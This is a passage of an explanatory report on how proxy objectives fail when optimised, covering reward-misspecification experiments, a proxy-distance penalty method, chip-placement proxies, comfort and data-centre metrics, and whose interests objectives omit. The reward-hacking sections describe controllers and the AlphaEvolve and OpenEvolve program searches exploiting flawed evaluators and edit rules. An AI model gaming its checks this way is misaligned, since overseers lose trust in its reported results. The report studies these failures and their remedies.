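| Video game | Weight on smooth movement too small | No fall |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Fall, but not abrupt |

Results can worsen abruptly, as they did when a controller was rewarded for average speed. The controller drives a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. Controllers with small networks merged the car, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Above a certain network size, they stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake for it, but average commuting time got much worse. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have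 seen sensible driving and missed the problem with the reward.

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, the precision of the controller's actions and the quality of its observations. In the video game whose reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, both rewards rose at first, but longer training then did harm. The same fault had seemed harmless when only the network grew, so the "no fall" entries in the table apply only to larger networks.

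In most cases the written and true rewards were still strongly and positively correlated, even in the trained controllers whose true reward had fallen. A good historical correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will remain reliable when it is optimised.

Whether these results are worse, however, depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the glucose simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, as the objective defined it, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 0.32 dollars, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A doctor might well prefer the larger networks. Similarly, the epidemic controller kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, and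 it counts as a failure only because early restrictions are unpopular.

These 2022 experiments used small networks in simulations. The researchers introduced the faults on purpose, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often engineers' own rewards fail. The important finding for a plant is that performance can worsen suddenly as optimisers get stronger, so a trend measured on weaker ones may not predict what a stronger one will do.

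### Staying close to the reference controller

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer usually imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a proxy that works under it. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow when people drive normally, since hardly anyone then stops indefinitely on a slip road.

By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, which in a plant would be the reference controller. The proxy must also have a positive correlation r with the true reward, measured over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The definition excludes disappointing improvements and bad results from a measure that was never related to the goal.

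The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure the gains in proxy reward and true reward over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time they spend on each combination of situation and action. Each combination has a ratio, which is the new policy's share divided by the base policy's share. χ² is the average of these ratios, weighted by the new policy's shares, minus 1. It is zero when the two policies have identical shares.

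In a hypothetical example, a heating controller has a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.3. The share of hours it spends in one operating mode is ten percentage points higher than the reference controller's, and nothing else changes within or outside that mode.

| | Familiar mode | Rare mode |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours, reference controller | 10% | 1% |
| Share of hours, new controller | 20% | 11% |
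| χ² | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Amount subtracted from the proxy gain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Lower limit on the true gain | +0.13 | −0.38 |

The formula guarantees a real improvement for the familiar mode. For the rare mode, the true result could be up to 0.38 standard deviations worse than before, even though the controller has moved by the same ten points and its score has risen by the same amount. The guarantee is weaker because the old records hold few hours in the rare mode, so the proxy could be badly wrong there without much effect on the overall correlation. The formula gives no guarantee if the new controller uses a mode that the reference controller never used.

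Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a controller to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for the controller's distance from the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be.

Distance from the base policy has to include differences in the situations that arise, not only in the actions. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy in each decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A heating controller that sets the water half a degree lower at every step could drain a tank of heat in the same way. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, and each of their detectors performed poorly on at least one task. The weakness of comparing only actions, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe, may be part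 of the reason.

They tested the method on several simulations, including versions of three from Pan and colleagues. In the glucose simulation, the true reward was now the patient's health and the proxy put the cost of insulin first, roughly the reverse of the earlier experiment. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood glucose |
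|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, kept close to the base policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 84% | 11% | 86% |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all three. Staying close to the base policy avoided this and also improved on existing practice, but the last row shows that it can limit the improvement. In the epidemic simulation, the controller achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. Measuring distance from the base policy in another way raised this to 21%. The best policy there is probably very different from the base policy, so a controller that has to stay close cannot reach it.

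A plant manager faces the same choice in deciding how far to let an optimiser depart from the old rules. Google's data-centre team gave up some savings by keeping its cooling system within a narrow operating range. Staying close to the old rules sacrifices little performance if they are already good, but if they are poor, the optimiser will retain many of their faults.

The results also slightly overstate the method's performance. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which a plant team could not do without measuring the true outcome. The formula suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r, which also depends on records of the true outcome under the reference controller.

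### Optimisers that write programs

A newer kind of optimiser searches over computer programs. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has two parts (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). A large language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, which is code that the user normally supplies, runs and scores each version. The high-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

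The evaluator is therefore the objective, and the search has far more room to find unexpected solutions than one that chooses twelve settings for a chiller plant. Companies are starting to use the system for practical work. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), who manage the product at Google, announced a restricted preview for cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. According to Digital Today, FM Logistic used it to shorten its delivery routes by more than 15,000 km a year. This company-reported figure has not been independently checked, and distance is itself a proxy for what the company wants.

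Developers and users agree that AI optimisers often find solutions that score well without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, call this a "cheating phenomenon". In some cases it happened because the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points when the condition had to hold everywhere. A plant objective that checks a temperature limit only every five minutes has the same weakness.

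In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The paper describes the search exploiting flaws in its evaluators as a frequent failure, a judgement based on interviews and messages rather than a count. One mathematician said that often, when the search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". An automated reviewer checked each evaluator for known weaknesses before the search began and caught many common ones, but new ones still emerged.

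The mathematicians succeeded by running a short search, looking at what it produced, correcting the evaluator and starting again. Although they were experts with a precise goal, most did not expect to specify it correctly on the first attempt. Still, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a specialist in the problem than with another user.

Selection makes a single mistake in the evaluator more serious. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one solution with an inflated score can become the parent of most later solutions, making the rest of the search meaningless. Its remedy is to run a second check on every candidate that passes the evaluator and exclude suspect ones as parents. This helps if the second check doesn't miss the same errors as the evaluator.

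Another remedy is to limit what the search may change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a computer systems paper, reports that letting the language model rewrite a whole program led to more frequent and subtler exploits than allowing only limited edits. But the software has to enforce such a limit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), on managing the working memory of language models, reports two exploits in OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. In both, the evaluator failed to check a requirement, and OpenEvolve did not enforce its own rule about which code the search could edit. The researchers corrected the evaluator and repeated the run in one case, and discarded the result in the other.

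Mathematicians can usually check whether a finished object has the required properties, but plant engineers may have to wait to discover a flaw. A schedule that neglects upkeep, for example, may look excellent for a year before the machines begin to fail.

### When limits and moderation are enough

Many engineers would say that these failures come from optimising a single number as far as possible, whereas sensible plants add constraints and stop when the results are good enough. The evidence partly supports this view. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards did no harm as the networks grew, and in the throughput example the faulty objective improves the plant at first.

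A manager who knows only roughly how much upkeep the machines need can still set a useful constraint. If the manager in that example requires at least 3 units of upkeep, the optimiser stops at 7 units of throughput, where true value is 4.38, close to the best possible 4.47. Any minimum between 2 and 8 units leaves the plant better off than it was at the start.

But the expert can only set a limit on upkeep if she thinks of it. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. This is a fair point about goals the expert has forgotten, but it is less convincing when she already knows them. The facility managers in the Trane trials could not put a number on how bad a violation was, but they could easily recognise one, so limits were easier for them to supply.

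Moderation has a different weakness because the score doesn't show when to stop. Throughput rises by one with every unit moved, even after the turning point. The team needs to measure the outcome separately, and the outcome must respond quickly enough for them to act on it. Moderate optimisation of heating is fairly safe because a cold workshop produces complaints within the hour. It is riskier when the harm is something like bearing wear, which may take years to appear.

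So the reply holds best for a plant where the important side effects are known and appear quickly, the software enforces limits, and the proxy has no very large errors within those limits. Where side effects are slow or unknown, staying near the reference controller protects better, because it restrains the optimiser in every direction without requiring a list of what might go wrong.

Even this protection can weaken if each new controller becomes the reference for the next. A plant that moves one unit a year from upkeep to throughput, starting from 2, changes little each year while its reported score keeps rising. True value doesn't fall below its starting level until the seventh year. To catch this earlier, the team would have to remeasure the correlation between throughput and true value under each new reference controller, because the correlation calculated under the original one doesn't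 describe the plant as it now runs.

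## Do common industrial measures track the outcomes they stand for?

Checking how well a proxy tracks an outcome requires measuring both, and the outcome is usually slow or expensive to measure. Researchers have still compared standard measures with their outcomes in chip design, indoor comfort and data-centre cooling.

### Estimated wirelength and the finished chip

Placement is the stage of chip design that determines where each component goes. A design may contain several hundred macros (large ready-made components such as memories) and millions of small logic gates called standard cells. Designers judge the finished chip by its power use, speed and area. Speed depends on timing, because each signal has to arrive before the next clock tick. The worst negative slack is how late the latest signal arrives, and the total negative slack is the sum of the delays of all late signals.

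Nobody knows these figures exactly until software has laid out the clock network and routed every wire. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) needed an average of 3.7 hours per layout for this. That is too slow for an optimiser that compares thousands of layouts, so it usually scores estimated wirelength, which takes seconds. For each connection, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adds its width to its height. For points at (0,0), (3,1) and (2,4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Many systems also penalise density (how tightly the components are packed) and congestion (how much of the wiring has to go through the same space).

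*See it to Place it* (2026) gives other reasons for using wirelength: longer wires add delay and use more power, timing also depends on choices made after placement, and many academic test circuits lack the data needed to calculate timing.

A chip layout with less total wire can still be slower, because each signal has to arrive before the next clock tick. Suppose the clock ticks every 1.0 nanoseconds and delay is proportional to wire length. In one layout, two signals take 0.9 nanoseconds each. In another, they take 0.5 and 1.1 nanoseconds. The second layout uses 11% less wire, but one signal arrives after the tick, so the whole chip has to run more slowly.

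ChiPBench, a benchmark published in 2024, takes AI-generated chip layouts through the complete design process. Chen and Han report that it covered six AI placement methods on 20 circuits, and that all six produced worse chips overall than the ordinary placer in OpenROAD, a free set of design tools. The macros' estimated wirelength had almost no correlation with the worst slack (−0.08).

Chen and Han then looked for the earliest stage at which an estimate becomes useful. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits by varying the settings of OpenROAD's placer and compared the layouts' ranking at each stage with their final ranking by worst slack.

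| Measure | Average correlation with final timing | Range over ten circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network exists | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing with the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after rough routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after full routing | 1 | – | 3.7 |

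With only 20 layouts per circuit, any single wirelength figure could be due to chance, but the average over ten circuits makes a strong relation unlikely. However, all the layouts came from one competent placer, so wirelength may still be useful for rejecting terrible layouts, such as one that scatters connected components across the chip.

A much better measure existed, but it took about 12 minutes per layout, which is too slow for every step of a search. Chen and Han therefore trained a neural network to predict timing almost instantly, using 5,000 layouts with rough routing that took about 63 hours to collect. On five circuits outside the training set, a placer guided by these predictions reduced the worst slack by 22% and the total slack by 51% compared with OpenROAD's placer. DREAMPlace, a placer that minimises wirelength, had the shortest estimated wires of the established methods in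 the comparison, but its worst slack was 61% larger than OpenROAD's.

The predictor is itself a proxy, and it became unreliable as the search continued. On one circuit, adjusting the layout to improve predicted timing also improved measured timing for about 20 steps. After step 22, measured timing got worse because the layout no longer resembled the predictor's training examples.

A predictor that learns from the wrong design stage can fail to improve the final result. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained a predictor in *LaMPlace*, because the later design stages take too much computation to run. *LaMPlace* reports an average improvement of 43.0% in worst slack. However, its predictor learned mainly from timing before the clock network exists, and Chen and Han found that this timing had a correlation of only 0.05 with final timing. In their comparison, LaMPlace's worst slack was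 32% worse than that of OpenROAD's placer.

Some optimisers use an estimate that takes even less computation because it counts only the wires between macros, which are few. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) recommends it for searches that need many evaluations, but warns that it may not reflect the quality of the final chip. It may not even reflect the final wirelength. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compared four settings of one placer and found a correlation of −0.474 between the macro estimate and the length of the finished wiring, so layouts with shorter estimates tended to end up with longer wires. An estimate that included the standard cells did better, with an average correlation of 0.520 within each circuit. The paper notes that the negative correlation may not apply to other placers.

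*EGGPlacer* also identifies a problem with pooling raw figures from many circuits in this kind of test. Large circuits have more wire than small ones by every measure, so the pooled correlation is high even if the estimate ranks the layouts of each circuit wrongly. An optimiser works on one circuit at a time, so only the ranking within a circuit matters. A factory that validates a proxy across plants of different sizes can make the same mistake.

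### The AlphaChip dispute

In 2021 Google researchers published a reinforcement learning system, now called AlphaChip, that places macros one at a time. Its reward is the negative of a "proxy cost" that combines wirelength, density and congestion. Critics have challenged the proxy, the system's training and computing needs, and the reproducibility of its results.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) argues that the proxy cost correlates too poorly with final chip quality to be a sound target. An earlier version of the study tested this on one circuit in 45-nanometre technology, which is much older than the technology Google designs for.

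In *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), AlphaChip's creators replied that the correlations were weak but positive for everything except area, which AlphaChip treats as a hard constraint. They objected that the critics had included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, excluding most of their own results, and that older technology probably needs different weights on density and congestion. They added that proxies in machine learning are often only weakly related to the goal, and that the developers of another placer, AutoDMP, had found that similar measures do correlate with final quality.

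Cheng and colleagues have since repeated the test in a 7-nanometre research technology, on 30 layouts with a proxy cost below 1.0. The last column of the table converts the newer correlations into the share of pairs of layouts that the proxy ranks correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Final measure | Correlation, 45 nm | Correlation, 7 nm | Pairs in the right order, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
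| Length of finished wiring | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66% |
| Worst slack | 0.200 | 0.051 | 53% |
| Total slack | 0.048 | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area | −0.010 | 0.058 | 53% |

With the newer technology, the proxy did better on wiring and power, as Goldie and colleagues might have hoped, but little better than guessing on timing. Their objection to the cut-off also applies to the new test, since comparing only good layouts weakens almost any correlation. But an optimiser has to choose among good layouts at the end of its search, which is when its designers most need the proxy to work.

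The result also depends heavily on which layouts are in the sample. Cheng and colleagues list nine repeated runs of the learning system on the same 7-nanometre circuit. Across these, the proxy ranks 31 of the 36 pairs of layouts correctly by total slack, a correlation of about 0.72. Nine layouts is a small sample, but the gap between 0.72 and 0.09 is a reason to distrust any single figure.

The table compares AlphaChip with human designers on BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometre technology, and shows more clearly what can go wrong. The AlphaChip layout started from Google's pre-trained model, so the common complaint that critics skipped pre-training doesn't apply.

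| | AlphaChip | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength score | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| Density score | 0.755 | 1.158 |
| Congestion score | 1.053 | 1.260 |
| Proxy cost (lower is better) | 0.970 | 1.263 |
| Power (milliwatts) | 4,569 | 4,470 |
| Worst slack (picoseconds) | −230 | −97 |
| Total slack (nanoseconds) | −1,486.5 | −321.9 |

The proxy cost is the wirelength score plus half the density score and half the congestion score. AlphaChip's layout scores better on density and congestion, but the human expert's scores better on wirelength and on every final measure. Both layouts passed the final routing checks, so AlphaChip's lower congestion score brought no visible benefit there. The weight on density and congestion would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.02 for the human layout to have the lower proxy cost. A weight that low might cause routing failures on another chip.

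Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with human experts on two large designs, each in three technologies. The human layout had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's in all six cases but better final results in five. Proxy cost was also a poor guide when comparing AlphaChip with simulated annealing, an older search method. Simulated annealing had the better proxy cost in six of nine cases, but AlphaChip had the better total slack in six of nine.

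Goldie and colleagues also have evidence about finished layouts. In 2020, engineers ranked layouts for 20 blocks of Google's AI processors by their final measures, without knowing who or what had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 with three ties and another 15 to 1 with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of processors.

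The company ran this comparison itself, and licence terms prevent it from publishing the details. Even taken at face value, the comparison supports the system more than the proxy, because engineers who look at the final measures before accepting a layout can discard those the proxy overrated. Both sides call the correlation weak, so they disagree less about the proxy than their tone suggests. A weak proxy can be good enough to generate candidates for engineers to check, but the evidence is against letting it choose the final layout.

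Designers knew that wirelength was an incomplete measure of quality. OpenROAD's placer already used information about how data flows through the chip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other factors that affect quality, including power delivery and the space around macros. It proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts, much as the Dow study inferred planners' weights from past plans.

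### Predicted comfort and reported comfort

A building controller needs a number for comfort, and few people would put up with a questionnaire every five minutes. The usual substitute is the predicted mean vote (PMV), a formula that estimates how a large group of people would rate their warmth on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). It uses the air temperature, the heat radiated by surrounding surfaces, the air speed, the humidity, and people's clothing and physical activity. A second formula gives the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people:

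PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²).

This comes to 5% at a PMV of 0, about 10% at ±0.5 and about 26% at ±1.

To use PMV in a reward, an engineer can subtract a penalty whenever it leaves a chosen range:

reward = −energy cost − w × max(0, |PMV| − 0.5).

The simpler option, which needs only a thermometer, is to penalise air temperatures outside a band such as 21 to 24 °C. PMV also accounts for clothing and activity, but most buildings have no sensor for either, so engineers enter typical values. If they assume jackets and the staff wear T-shirts, the controller can keep the office too cold without penalty.

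Both rewards treat every point inside the range as equally good. In winter, an optimiser that is also penalised for energy use will tend to settle at the cold edge, where PMV is −0.5. The formula predicts twice as many dissatisfied people there as at a PMV of 0. If the formula is slightly wrong, the occupants may spend all day outside the intended range.

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and Parkinson, 2019) compared the PMV formula's predictions of how warm or cold people feel with people's own reports. The reports came from the Global Thermal Comfort Database II, the largest collection of its kind, produced by ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers. The formula predicted the reported sensation correctly only 34% of the time. Picking one of the scale's seven points at random would be right 14% of the time.

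The 34% score is low, but PMV predicts an average, so matching individual votes is a harsh test. If three of ten people in a room vote −1, four vote 0 and three vote +1, a PMV of 0 is exactly right for the group but matches only four votes. A controller for an open-plan office can do little about such differences, since everyone gets the same air. The 34% figure is more worrying in a private office, where the individual's vote is the one that matters.

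Specialists have long known that PMV differs from reported sensation, but they still use it. Li, Rezgui and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an adaptation table to enhance the accuracy*, note that the main comfort standards, ASHRAE 55 and ISO 7730, use PMV extensively despite this discrepancy. They analysed part of ASHRAE's database to develop a table of corrections. An engineer who chooses PMV because it is in the standard is therefore using a measure with a known error.

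Demanding more precision from the PMV formula would not help. The strictest comfort category in the standards allows only a PMV between −0.2 and 0.2. Errors in measuring or estimating the inputs can be as large as that range, and field data suggest that occupants can't tell this category from the next one. An optimiser with this range as a hard constraint could use a lot of energy without making occupants noticeably more comfortable.

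Occupants' own reports of how warm they feel are a better measure. Engineers can collect these for a few weeks and adjust the formula's assumed activity level until its predictions match. This needs little equipment but takes people's time, and the team has to repeat it when the season or the occupants change. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't.

### Power usage effectiveness and server fans

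Data centres commonly judge their cooling by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power use to the power used by its computing equipment. Google's first cooling system used PUE as its score. According to Electronics Cooling's *The Impact of Hybrid Cooling on the Power and Computational Efficiency* (2019), Christopher Malone and Christian Belady proposed the measure in 2006, and the Green Grid, an industry group, popularised it from 2007.

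The power used by the fans inside servers counts as computing power. In a hypothetical example, an operator lets the air entering the servers get warmer, so the cooling plant uses less power but the server fans speed up.

| | Cooler air | Warmer air |
|---|---|---|
| Original computing load (kW) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Additional server-fan power (kW) | 0 | 60 |
| Cooling (kW) | 200 | 150 |
| Total (kW) | 1,200 | 1,210 |
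| PUE | 1.20 | 1.14 |

PUE improves although the data centre uses 10 kW more to do the same work. The change saves energy only if the fans use less than 50 kW of extra power, but PUE improves however much they use. If cooling had stayed at 200 kW, the extra fan power would still have lowered PUE to 1.19. An optimiser that controls the air temperature and minimises PUE is therefore rewarded for making the server fans use more power.

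ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, guidance from the US government's energy-efficiency programme, gives a more extreme example. An operator raises the inlet air from 79 to 84 °F (26 to 29 °C). Cooling energy falls by 10%, but the servers use 20% more, mostly for their fans. Total consumption rises by 8%, or 80,000 kWh. If the building uses energy only for cooling and computing, these figures imply that PUE improves from 1.67 to 1.50. The guidance presents these round figures as an illustration, not as measurements from a real site.

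Measurements are harder to find. Upsite's *Airflow Management Considerations for a New Data Center*, a blog post from a company that sells airflow products, describes a test that Hewlett-Packard reported in 2011. The engineers ran a specified task at four inlet temperatures and counted all the energy involved, including cooling, conversion losses and lighting. PUE fell as the air got warmer. Upsite cites the test among early evidence that total energy use might rise even as PUE improves. Servers have changed a lot since 2011, so the test is a poor guide to the temperature at which total energy use might start to rise today.

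On another page, however, ENERGY STAR states that any data centre will save energy by raising temperatures, and that most recent equipment tolerates inlet air of up to 95 °F (35 °C). The two pages are probably compatible if they refer to different starting temperatures. The servers in the 84 °F example work best up to 80 °F (27 °C). Below such a threshold, the fans barely speed up as the air warms, so they offset little of the energy saved on cooling. Above it they speed up much more, and a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so running 25% faster takes almost twice the power. The case in the table is therefore possible, but the published evidence doesn't show how often it happens.

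PUE can also get worse when a data centre uses less power. Mission Critical's *PUE Not the Whole Story* gives the example of replacing old servers with more efficient ones. Suppose the power used for computing falls from 1,000 to 700 kW and the power used for cooling falls from 200 to 160 kW. The total drops by 340 kW, but PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.23. An optimiser told to minimise PUE might therefore keep running the inefficient servers if it could choose which ones to use.

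The trade press and ENERGY STAR discuss these flaws, and correcting for the fans is fairly simple. Mission Critical's *Beyond PUE* argues that server-fan power should count as cooling, because it does no computing. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 kW already went to fans. With fans counted as cooling, the ratio is 1,200/950, or 1.26, before the change and 1,210/950, or 1.27, after it. The ratio now gets worse when total power rises. The correction requires measuring power inside each server instead of at the rack.

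When a site's computing work is steady, the simplest alternative is its main electricity meter reading, which already includes the fans' electricity use. When the work varies, a low reading may only mean that the site did less work, so the operator also has to measure its output. Electronics Cooling describes one such measure for scientific computers, calculations per second per watt. This is harder to apply to a centre that runs search, video and email together, because someone has to decide how much each kind of work counts, such as how many emails equal one video.

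## Whose interests does an expert-written objective leave out?

A data centre's main electricity meter measures the whole site's electricity use but not its water use. Operators can often save electricity by evaporating more water, and the people who share the water supply rarely have a say in the operator's objective.

### Water and electricity

Water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat per litre when it evaporates, so a cooling tower that removes 1,000 kWh of heat purely by evaporation loses about 1,500 litres. Dry systems, which blow air over sealed coils, lose almost no water, but they usually need more electricity, particularly on hot days.

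In an invented example, evaporative cooling uses 1.5 cubic metres of water for every 1,000 kWh of heat removed and saves 150 kWh of electricity compared with dry cooling. The electricity is worth 15 euros at 10 cents per kWh, and the water costs 3 euros at a tariff of 2 euros per cubic metre. An objective that counts only energy, like the reward in the Trane trials, favours evaporation, and so does one that includes the water bill. The optimiser would switch to dry cooling only if the objective valued water at more than 10 euros per cubic metre. A town in a drought might value its water that highly, but the operator pays only the tariff.

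The timing of water use matters too, because cooling towers evaporate most in hot weather, when rivers and reservoirs are often low. A yearly limit can therefore leave the worst weeks unprotected. Many power stations also evaporate water, so saving electricity may save water elsewhere, but the benefit may go to a different river basin. An objective that adds up all the water treats the two basins as interchangeable, and residents of the drier one would probably disagree.

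### Two ways to count a flood

Experts who include an outside interest still have to choose a formula for it. In a 2017 study of "rival framings" for operating reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, Quinn and colleagues found that different formulations of the problem led to different operating policies and flood risks.

A technical choice can favour one group over another. Suppose a reservoir operator can choose between two policies. Releasing water early makes room for a big flood, but it swamps some farmland and causes 3 million euros of damage every year. Holding the water back causes no damage in 99 years out of 100, and 200 million euros of damage to a city in the remaining year.

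| | Release early | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per year (million euros) | 3 | 2 |
| Damage in the worst year (million euros) | 3 | 200 |

A reservoir optimiser set to minimise average flood damage holds water back, which suits the farmers, while one set to minimise damage in the worst year releases it early, which suits the city. A report could call either objective "flood damage", and an engineer could choose one without realising that she had favoured one group over the other.

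### Boston's school timetable

A dispute over school start times in Boston is easier to examine because both the goals and the objections are public. Start times affect costs because one bus can serve several schools if they open at different hours. In 2017 the school district ran a competition for a better system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the case in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

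The district's objective was to start high schools later so that teenagers could sleep, and to finish elementary schools earlier so that young children got home before dark. The objective also included supporting pupils with special needs, cutting costs, and sharing the popular start times more equally among racial groups. Under the old timetable, 39% of white pupils started between 8 and 9 a.m., and they were the only group for whom this was the most common start time. The new timetable gave about 54% of pupils in each major group a start in that hour.

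The district had sought the public's views, reaching about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff through 17 meetings and other outreach. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, community feedback determined the criteria that the MIT tool used to compare timetables.

In December 2017, the district published new times for 105 of its 125 schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. One elementary school would finish at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10 p.m., and parents expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, would open at 7:15 a.m. instead of 8:30 a.m. The district had promised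 exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the timetable, and about 80 parents, pupils, politicians and others testified against it. Members of the MIT team noticed that most critics at the school committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also objected, although the plan was supposed to help minority families. Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports that the branch was concerned the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. The branch and another civil rights group argued that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust.

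Some families were pleased, especially those with children in high school, but the superintendent withdrew the timetable on 22 December. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), that the changes disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended. Boston kept the new bus routes, which save an estimated 3 to 5 million dollars a year, and gave up as much as 15 million in further savings.

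All the goals that The Regulatory Review lists depend on the final timetable, not on how far each school moves from its current start time. Under those goals, an elementary school that moves from 9:30 to 7:15 counts the same as one that has always opened at 7:15. The difference matters to families at the first school, who have arranged jobs, childcare and other children's schools around the 9:30 start.

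The equity goal had a similar flaw. It compared start times between groups, but the civil rights organisations were worried about the burden of changing them. A parent with fixed shifts may find the same new start time much harder to manage than a parent who can work from home.

Observers draw different lessons from Boston's new timetable. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) blame policymakers and developers for overlooking important values and constraints of the people affected. Goodman quotes the MIT professor Joichi Ito, who believes people would have agreed that the timetable was better overall if they had understood its goals. Goodman thinks that more explanation might have helped, but that people who lose from any redistribution will probably object. Boston never tested Ito's view, because families couldn't try out the model and the meetings hadn't made clear how their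 own days would change.

### The case for leaving it to experts

Even after Boston, there are good reasons for experts, rather than the public, to write the objective. Experts know what is feasible and safe. Residents who vote for a cooler hot-water tank to save gas may not know that dangerous bacteria can grow in lukewarm water. The facility managers in the Trane trials needed many discussions to state their own limits, and people at a public meeting would do much worse.

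Experts also answer for failures and, unlike a crowd of voters, may have a licence to lose. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, hope that designers of algorithms in safety-critical fields will become more like civil engineers, with skills that public authorities can certify.

The objective may also include outside interests already. A plant must comply with noise limits, discharge permits, labour law and its contracts, and engineers can enter all of these as hard constraints. Elected bodies set many of these limits, so they arguably have a better claim to speak for the neighbours than the people who attend a consultation. Even Lee and colleagues, who favour participation, accept that an organisation with a legitimate measure of success can design an algorithm alone, and that this costs less.

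### What expertise does not settle

These arguments are strongest on safety and feasibility. But after engineers have excluded every dangerous or impossible plan, thousands may remain, and choosing among them means deciding whose losses matter more. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that writing an objective immediately involves value judgements, such as which goals to include and how to weigh them. They imagine a company board that might use its earnings to pay dividends, but might put more into wages if it included a union representative. The board could not determine which choice is right by learning more about finance.

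An expert's choice of proxy can also harm people she never meets. Laufer and colleagues cite an algorithm that helped allocate health services to about 200 million Americans a year. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted their future health costs instead. Black patients had historically had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so the algorithm recommended extra help for too few of them.

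The argument that law already protects outsiders also has a weakness, because a legal constraint doesn't affect the choice among plans that satisfy it. Laufer and colleagues point out that the best-scoring plan tends to lie on the limit. If a developer has to include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable building often has exactly that number. They compare two ways of running a city's transport. A private operator maximises profit and provides the access its contract requires, while a public agency maximises access within its budget. Both take account of access and cost, but they can produce very different services.

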